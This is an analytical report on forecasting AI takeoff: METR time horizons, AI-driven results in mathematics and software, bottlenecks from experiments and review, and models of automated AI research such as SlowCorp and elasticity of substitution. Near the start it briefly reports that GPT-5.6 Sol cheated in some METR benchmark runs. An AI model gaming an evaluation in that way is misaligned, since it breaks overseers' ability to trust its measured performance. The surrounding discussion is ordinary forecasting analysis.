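In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this looked much too low. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks.

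METR has three time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated in some runs. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in human working time, doubles every 3.6 months.

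### A week of work is not a week of waiting

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works on them. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they need fewer steps. Agents often write a program in one go and look up less. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours.

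Faster hardware would let a model finish tasks sooner without changing its horizon, so a forecaster who looked only at the horizon would miss the speedup. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol is the same model in Ultrafast mode as in standard service, so it should succeed at the same tasks in both.

The difference can be much larger when a model answers without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that GPT-6 Astra can then do about half of the tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. At 50 tokens a second, it would write a ten-token answer in a fifth of a second. The researchers had predicted a time horizon of only 7 minutes for 2028.

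METR's time horizon is closer to a measure of serial depth, meaning how much work has to be done in sequence, than of the total amount of work, although it expresses that depth in human hours. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

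### What the hours distort

Equal steps in human time need not be equally hard for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. So a steady doubling of the horizon doesn't have to mean steady progress in ability.

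The time a task takes people also leaves much of its difficulty for AI unexplained. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times are often estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, a possibility that remains untested.

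The result also depends on which people METR times. Its contractors have about five years of experience on average but have never seen the project, so METR compares their work to a new employee's. Someone who knew the project well might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

METR's original tasks also differ from real work in that they have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious problem for forecasts about whole jobs, but less so for forecasts about tasks that a computer can check.

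METR's own update describes a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### When is a machine at human level?

Surveys usually ask when AI will reach human level and how long it will then take to go far beyond it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put both questions to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people answered. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that it would exist by 2040. The median estimate of the chance that AI would greatly surpass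 every human in most professions was 10% within two years of its arrival and 75% within thirty years.

The answers varied a great deal between groups. The median answer to the thirty-year question was 90% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers.

The question combines two distances, from a typical worker's level to the best worker's and from there to well beyond it. Even the first has taken machines very different amounts of time in different fields. Chess programs could play like ordinary club players in the late 1960s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. Go programs went from strong amateur play to beating the best professionals in about four years. One of Müller and Bostrom's experts complained that they couldn't say what a "typical human" was.

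A stricter definition of human level can shorten a forecast takeoff even if the expected progress in AI stays the same. Suppose AI overtakes people at writing software in 2026 and at plumbing, the last task, in 2040. If human level means being better than people at every task, AI reaches it in 2040, after 14 years of writing better software. The takeoff from human level to far beyond it then looks short because most of the progress came before 2040.

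The definition of a milestone also affects how stable its forecast looks. Sarma and colleagues report that within a year the median forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

In 2017 Kevin Kelly, who coined the term "thinkism", argued in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that human level is not a real point on any scale. He describes intelligence as a mixture of many abilities, so animals can't be ranked in a single line. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Kelly also thinks human minds are specialised rather than general, because they evolved to help one species survive. He expects AI to produce many unfamiliar kinds of mind, none of them better than people at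 everything.

Kelly is right that there need not be a single moment when AI matches people. But one mind can be ahead of another on nearly all the dimensions of intelligence, as an adult is better than a small child at most abilities. In takeoff forecasts, an AI also only needs to beat people at the work that makes better AI.

He also wrote that he could find no evidence of AI performance doubling at regular intervals. METR's time horizon now doubles regularly, but that doesn't necessarily mean intelligence itself is doubling. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, on which one degree is always the same difference in temperature. Without equal units, nobody can say whether progress is exponential or whether one model was a bigger advance than another. A time horizon avoids part of this problem if people read it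 literally, as a statement about which tasks an AI can do.

### Tests made for people

Comparisons with humans can also go wrong within a single test. In their 2024 paper on anthropocentric bias and artificial cognition, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Psychologists know that a child may fail a reasoning test because the instructions were confusing. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often forget to make this allowance for language models, and so take a failure as proof that the model lacks the ability.

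Earlier researchers had concluded that language models handled deeply nested sentences less reliably than people did, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, the models did better than the people had.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a correct method because people don't use it. A model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar procedure can add if the procedure works on new examples, not only on those from its training. Researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings to tell which kind of procedure it uses.

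Tests made for people can exaggerate ability too. A law student who passes an exam can usually do related things that the exam leaves out, such as noticing that a client has misunderstood a question, but a model with the same score may not be able to. The model's training data may also have included the questions. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have found material from many widely used tests in training data. METR found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it.

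### Why forecasters keep human units

Despite these faults, human units help people answer practical questions. An employer deciding whether to give a job to an AI already knows how many staff hours the work takes. If a task takes an employee 40 hours and checking the AI's version takes four, the employer can see that using the AI could save 36 hours, which a count of operations or parameters wouldn't show.

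Governments need measures that officials can understand and act on. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will trigger a policy review, such as AI becoming able to complete several-week software projects on its own. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which many governments support. Forecasters also rely on the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes it, quotes the AI Futures Project as calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

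People are also the only other workers who can attempt the same tasks, so they provide a baseline that doesn't change with each new model. Forecasts of takeoff, though, need the clock time the AI took as well as the horizon. METR doesn't publish exact times because they depend heavily on which company runs the model and how the agent is set up. If two agents have the same 40-hour horizon, one could take eight hours on a task that the other finishes in thirty minutes. The faster agent could then complete 16 rounds of work in the time the slower one takes to complete one.

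Human baselines will become harder to obtain as tasks get longer. METR would have to wait a year to time a person on a one-year project. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold in that time.

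## Where AI has sped up work and where it has had to wait

By late 2026, AI systems had done enough research and programming to provide a first test of the dispute over thinkism. If slow thinking is the bottleneck, AI should have brought finished results forward by years, whereas if Kelly is right, it should have produced many ideas that then had to wait for something else. Both have happened, and fields differ largely because their work has to wait for different things.

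### Mathematics

If faster thinking shortens calendar time anywhere, it should do so in mathematics, because proving a theorem doesn't require a laboratory. Checking a proof used to require a referee, who might take months or years, but a computer can now check one written in Lean.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Williams calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In August the company published ten more results. A post by thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. In September a newer model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations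 of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on 20 November, exactly six months after the first announcement.

The largest test was in October. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

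Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) break down the 372 in *On mass-produced math*. The manuscripts fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

The work took very little calendar time. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that training began on 28 August and that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September. The October release came 39 days after training started. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for individuals.

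Much of this gain came from throughput. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, a single copy working through all 4,000 problems one at a time would need 12,000 hours, or more than 16 months. Thousands of copies could finish in an afternoon because most of the problems don't depend on each other.

Some of the results do build on others. One manuscript answers Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any procedure can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The argument relies on two other new results from the same release, so it holds only if they are correct. Four more papers cite the release's best-known result, which shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a large region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Human mathematicians often wait years for a colleague to supply a result they need, while the model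 produced several successive steps within weeks.

These results are hard to convert into a speedup, because a problem open for thirty years may have had only a few months of serious attention. The model also made no reported progress on about 91% of the problems, so there is no speedup to measure for those. The problems it solved may have been easier than they looked, or neglected.

### From proof to understanding

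Levent Alpöge spent months guiding Claude to a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In an article that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasts this with OpenAI's single prompts. Kakaes adds in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that this proof, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise. Months is still a short time for a problem that had been open for 167 years.

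Volunteers checked the proof in about a day, although it contained 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how they did it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several programs written in different languages then checked every step.

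AI can speed up the checking of ordinary written proofs too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours of its release.

Understanding Alpöge's proof will take much longer. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day. Experts told Quanta Magazine that they couldn't make sense of the outline he published, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. Some of the October papers are also hard to follow. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution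 to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

This delay matters if people have to understand a proof before anyone can use it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some once mathematicians have absorbed the new ideas, unless people leave understanding and applying them to AI as well. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem suggests that AI can do this work, since a model used new results there without people having to understand them first. So mathematics can now advance faster than mathematicians can follow it, but the benefits to the rest of the world may still depend on how quickly people can read and understand the results.

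### Proofs about software

Formal verification means proving that a program has some property, such as never crashing, instead of testing it on examples. A computer can check these proofs, as it can with theorems in Lean, so a model can try a proof, find where it fails and try again without needing a person to check it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In some cases it found bugs and had to fix them before the proof would work. By comparison, experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system kernel (the system's innermost part).

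Multiplying 20 person-years by 123 would greatly exaggerate the gain. The seL4 team proved that an entire kernel does what its specification requires. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which is useful but much easier to prove. Person-years also measure effort, not calendar time, so a team of ten can do 20 person-years of work in two years. The project is good evidence that verification now takes little enough effort to use widely, but weaker evidence of how much sooner a proof as demanding as seL4's would arrive.

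### Waiting for other people

Computers cannot check whether most software is good, because that depends on what its users want. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use the result.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) tracked 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output using AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra code doesn't seem to have been worse, at least in ways that anyone noticed.

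But the firm had set a target for output, and developers can raise their count of pull requests by splitting one large change into two small ones. If the number of changes doubles and their size stays the same, a developer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code will need two, unless AI does some of the reading.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a second study, in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so the gain was smaller the further a measure was from writing code.

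The number of releases may understate the benefit, because a release with twice as many new features still counts as one. Some of the extra code may also go into private tools. But these explanations account less well for the download figures. People download a program only when they want it, and faster programming doesn't give them more time to try new software.

These delays come from people, not nature, so they could shrink. A company could let AI review routine changes, as mathematicians now let Lean check proofs. But it would have to trust the AI, and no program can certify that a design is sensible the way Lean certifies a proof.

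### Attacks that only need to be faster

In computer crime, speed matters even without better ideas. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to better ones. The agency found nothing new in their methods, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

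An old method of attack can succeed more often when it gets faster, because attackers have to exploit a flaw before defenders fix it. Suppose a company takes two weeks to install a security update, and criminals need a month to work out how to exploit the flaw that the update repairs. The company fixes the flaw before the criminals can use it. If AI cuts their month to three days, they have eleven days to break in, even though their methods haven't changed.

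The defenders' two weeks may be hard to shorten, because staff have to test the update and find a time when they can switch the system off. Attackers don't have to wait, since they don't mind if something breaks.

In the same report, the agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Trying a known trick a thousand times faster doesn't help if the trick never works on the target system. Speed alone is therefore most dangerous against the many defenders who are slow.

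### Waiting for experiments

Scientists who need measurements have gained less than mathematicians. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would free enough time to do about 21% more of the same work.

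About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

Science can speed up even while its backlog of untested hypotheses grows. A laboratory that produces ten hypotheses a month and tests eight adds two a month to its backlog. If AI helped it produce twenty and test ten, the backlog would grow five times as fast, but the laboratory would also test 25% more hypotheses. A longer list can even help, because it gives researchers more to choose from. If AI also helps them pick the most promising hypotheses, as in Luuk's simulation, they may need fewer tests for each discovery. The survey records what scientists believed about their own time and backlogs, so it can't show whether they made more discoveries.

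Duraisamy (2025), an engineer at the University of Michigan, had described the same problem a year earlier in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*. He suggests that producing new hypotheses "might be the easy part", and that the challenge is to find out quickly which are worth anything. His example is protein crystallography, in which researchers crystallize a protein and use X-rays to work out its shape. A single experiment can take months and cost thousands of dollars. Simulations are quicker but introduce errors of their own. Duraisamy also argues that human judgment will always be indispensable because experimental results are ambiguous. The cost of experiments doesn't justify this much stronger claim, since an AI might learn to interpret ambiguous results as well as a person does.

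### Twenty-one hours and several weeks

An announcement by Anthropic in September 2026 illustrates the gap between searching and testing. The company said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing system CRISPR. The search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as one person works in ten years. By early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

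A few weeks is short compared with the 25 years scientists took to turn CRISPR itself into a tool. But more searching wouldn't have shown what the enzyme does, because that usually requires making it and testing it on living cells or purified molecules. The search was fast partly because biologists had already spent decades collecting and sequencing the DNA.

The 21 hours may also leave out human thinking. In CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its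 own?* (2026), The New York Times reports Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

The dispute over credit also affects the evidence on speed. If the agents found the system with little help, a day of machine work replaced what might have been years of human searching. If people told them where to look, the time should be counted from when those people began working on the problem. The same doubt applies to any headline that gives only the running time of the final search.

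### Robots

Some experiments are slow because people have to handle the equipment. Robots could shorten these delays, since an automated laboratory or factory can run all night.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less reliably. Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

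Both figures are success rates, so these tests show that machines are learning to do physical work, but not that the work is getting faster. A robot that packs one part a minute and fails 4% of the time makes a mistake about every 25 minutes, so someone has to stay nearby to deal with it. Until robots become much more reliable, they will save less human time than the success rates suggest. Even a robot that never failed would have to wait for the cells to grow, although it could prepare the next batch meanwhile.

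### What the figures imply for faster systems

The results fit Amdahl's law, under which the part of a project that doesn't speed up limits the whole. The study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang even allows a rough estimate of that part. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding, and an increase of 30% means 1.3 times as many releases. If coding got 2.8 times faster and nothing else changed, the formula gives:

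1.3 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/2.8), so p ≈ 0.36

On this reading, coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. The table shows what would happen if AI made coding even faster and everything else took as long as before.

| Speed of coding | Releases |
|---|---|
| 2.8 times as fast | 1.30 times as many |
| 10 times as fast | 1.48 times as many |
| 100 times as fast | 1.55 times as many |
| Infinitely fast | 1.56 times as many |

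The estimate is crude, because 180% was the largest increase the researchers found and more activity isn't the same as more speed. But it shows why a far faster programmer might hardly change the number of releases.

But the 36% reflects what AI was doing when the researchers collected their data. A more capable system might also test the program, write its documentation and decide what to build next. If AI made the coding and half of the remaining work a hundred times faster, releases would roughly triple. The studies can't show how much of that remaining work AI will take over, because they covered systems that weren't doing it. The people in the studies had also had little time to reorganise their work around AI.

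Mathematics doesn't settle the question either. Marcus (2026) points out in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI disclosed very little about its methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the model's ability would carry over to other subjects. The model might be a step towards general intelligence, or its success might depend on working in a field where computers can check the answers. Williams also raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

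None of these cases isolates the effect of speed. The models were faster than people, but they also ran in large numbers and had knowledge that no single person has. A better test would run the same model at two speeds. Cerebras did this with the standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, but on office tasks in which the model waits only for other programs. Nobody has published the same comparison for a project that must wait for a reviewer or a cell culture.

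## Whether faster researchers would speed up AI research

In most takeoff forecasts, speed matters most once AI systems take over AI research. This research falls between mathematics, where a computer can check a proof as soon as someone writes it, and biology, where cells take a fixed time to grow. Its experiments are computer programs, so researchers don't have to wait for natural processes. But the programs need expensive chips, and training a large model can take months.

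In a typical experiment, researchers train one model with a small change to the way it learns and one without the change, then compare the results. A researcher who thought fifty times as fast would plan the experiment and write the code much sooner, but the training would take as long as before. Buying more chips shortens the training only up to a point, because training adjusts a model's weights many thousands of times in a row, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last.

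These experiments use a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for the final training of models it released and 90% for experiments. Faster researchers could save some of that computing by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. Forecasters disagree about how far this could make up for a lack of chips.

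### Three companies with the same computing power

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) presents a thought experiment about how much more a company would achieve if its researchers had more time to think. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three AI companies that use the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
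| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Usual mix at a leading company that has hired rapidly | Equal to the 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp represents an AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 artificial researchers work 50 times as fast as people, partly because they work around the clock, which gives them three times a person's working hours.

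Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, about five weeks, to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. On that guess, the extra time and staff make NormalCorp at least ten times as productive with the same computing. They argue that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring at least a similar gain, and their best guess is a factor of 20. A year's progress in algorithms would then take about 18 days.

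AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many researcher-years as NormalCorp, so a 20-fold gain already allows for large losses. Some come from duplicated work, since Greenblatt and Lifland treat 50 times as many researchers as worth only about three times as much. The rest come from the shortage of computing. The economist Karthik Tadepalli quotes a later formula of Greenblatt's for this shortage in a post about Anthropic, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026):

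Software progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If 50 times the staff counts as 3.2 times the labour, and each researcher works 50 times as fast, AutomatedCorp has 160 times as much labour as NormalCorp. With the same computing power, the formula implies that it would progress about 16 times as fast, before counting its researchers' higher quality.

### Is the comparison symmetrical?

The argument works only if adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts. One of several reasons to doubt this is that people need time to get started on a project, so a week may be worth much less than a fiftieth of a year. Greenblatt and Lifland accept this point and suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead of one.

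A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher, and asked what anyone would do with so many. The commenter argued that AI companies have adapted to their current ratio of labour to computing. A company that had always had few people and vast numbers of chips would have automated much of its work long ago, and would train its models in a day. SlowCorp would struggle partly because its methods don't suit its resources, and AutomatedCorp, which has fifty years to change its methods, doesn't have a corresponding advantage. The commenter concluded that the right comparison is with a SlowCorp that had always worked under these conditions, though the commenter had no idea how fast that company would be.

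This objection weakens the argument considerably, because the 10-fold guess comes from imagining a present-day company that suddenly loses most of its staff and time. The objection doesn't show, however, that AutomatedCorp would be slow.

Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate another asymmetry with a wheat farm, which would grow far less with a hundredth of its usual water but not much more with a hundred times as much, unless it also had more land. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in 2012. If the field had needed a fixed balance between people and chips, that growth should have caused problems along the way.

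They also make a Copernican argument. Suppose that aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people have the same chips. To the aliens, a human company would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. By Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate, the aliens would be wrong to argue that extra speed would hardly help because computing already limited their research. Unless we know that extra speed stops helping just above the human level, we should not assume that we are more likely than the aliens to be right when we make the same argument.

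The reply works against anyone who simply assumes that the human level is the limit. But unlike the speed of neurons, the balance between staff and chips results from companies' spending choices, and companies have little reason to keep buying chips if more researchers would help more. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that money can't buy much faster or much better researchers, so companies have never been able to choose the kind of labour that AI might provide.

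### How far thinking can replace computing

Economists describe this dispute with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips and companies respond by using 2% more chips per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, more of either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, as land does on the wheat farm.

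A standard formula combines labour, L, and computing, K, into a single amount of research effort. With equal weight on each, it is:

Effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows what happens to research effort when labour changes and computing stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | One fiftieth of the labour | 50 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
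| 0.5 | 25.5 times slower | 2.0 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
| 1 | 7.1 times slower | 7.1 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
| 2 | 3.1 times slower | 16 times faster | 250,000 times faster |

With these weights, the SlowCorp comparison is symmetrical only when σ is exactly 1, the value Greenblatt's formula assumes. If σ is 0.5, SlowCorp could be very slow while AutomatedCorp is only twice as fast as NormalCorp. So even someone who shares the intuition about SlowCorp needs to know σ to draw a conclusion about AutomatedCorp's speed.

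Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from figures on wages, chip prices, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies had shifted heavily towards chips. This gave a σ of 2.58. With that value in the formula above, 50 times the labour would make research about 19 times as fast.

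Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that researchers may learn little about a large model from experiments on small ones, and so might need experiments at nearly full size. Individual operations had become cheaper, but a full-size experiment had become more expensive because the models had grown so much. With this change, their estimate fell to −0.10, which they could not distinguish from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour brings no progress without extra experiments.

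The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and they include only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. For the same year, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 90% for experiments' share of computing. Different definitions may explain some of this gap, but an error in the ratio could badly distort the estimate for full-size experiments.

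### Do experiments have to be large?

Which estimate is more plausible depends on how well experiments on small models predict results in large ones. One reader of the SlowCorp post asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which was probably too weak to show any benefit. Other readers noted that many ideas look promising in small models and then fail in large ones. Greenblatt replied that an automated company could aim for a smaller model. If it trained its best model with a thousandth of the computing power, it would lose a little over four years of algorithmic progress, but could run many experiments at close to full size. If its algorithms improved 20 times as fast, it would make up the loss within a few months.

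Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers how much it matters for forecasts that some algorithms help large models more than small ones. In his made-up example, a method makes a small model 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If researchers use today's large models to compare algorithms from several years apart, some of the improvement they measure comes from growth in computing and would stop if that growth stopped. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare algorithms every few months, during which model size hardly changes, so their figures should be only slightly too high. He asks the companies to publish the data needed to check this.

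In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Kaplan also reported that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing it used for training. The paper still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with the claim about algorithms, because companies need computing to find better ones.

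Kaplan's figure makes full-size experiments look less scarce. Ten million H100s running at 40% of their top speed for a year could complete about 1,250 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. But Greenblatt and Lifland imagine that AutomatedCorp's researchers took about 10²⁸ operations to train, and the same chips could complete only 12 or 13 runs of that size. Whether experiments limit progress therefore depends partly on how large the best models become.

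### Whether ideas get harder to find

Even researchers with enough chips may find each improvement harder than the last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives this as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. People find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the same pace takes more and more effort. His example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

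Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources used to increase it. In chess, exponential growth in computing has brought only a linear rise in ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. His point that ideas get harder to find is more important, because it applies to research output however we measure intelligence.

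An intelligence explosion could still happen even if ideas get harder to find, because progress in AI also supplies more artificial researchers. Forecasters compare the two effects using r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Over four decades, research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times, so r was around 5. Density therefore grew faster than research effort, even though chip research became much harder.

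AI software can use its own gains directly. When it becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. If computing for experiments isn't a limit and AI can do all the research, the time for each doubling follows from r:

Time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

| r | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14 months | 24 months | 57 months |
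| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 3.6 | 12 months | 7.3 months | 1.6 months | 4 days |

Yudkowsky's 2008 model of chip designers kept the work needed for each doubling constant. Here the work grows, and progress slows down if r is below 1.

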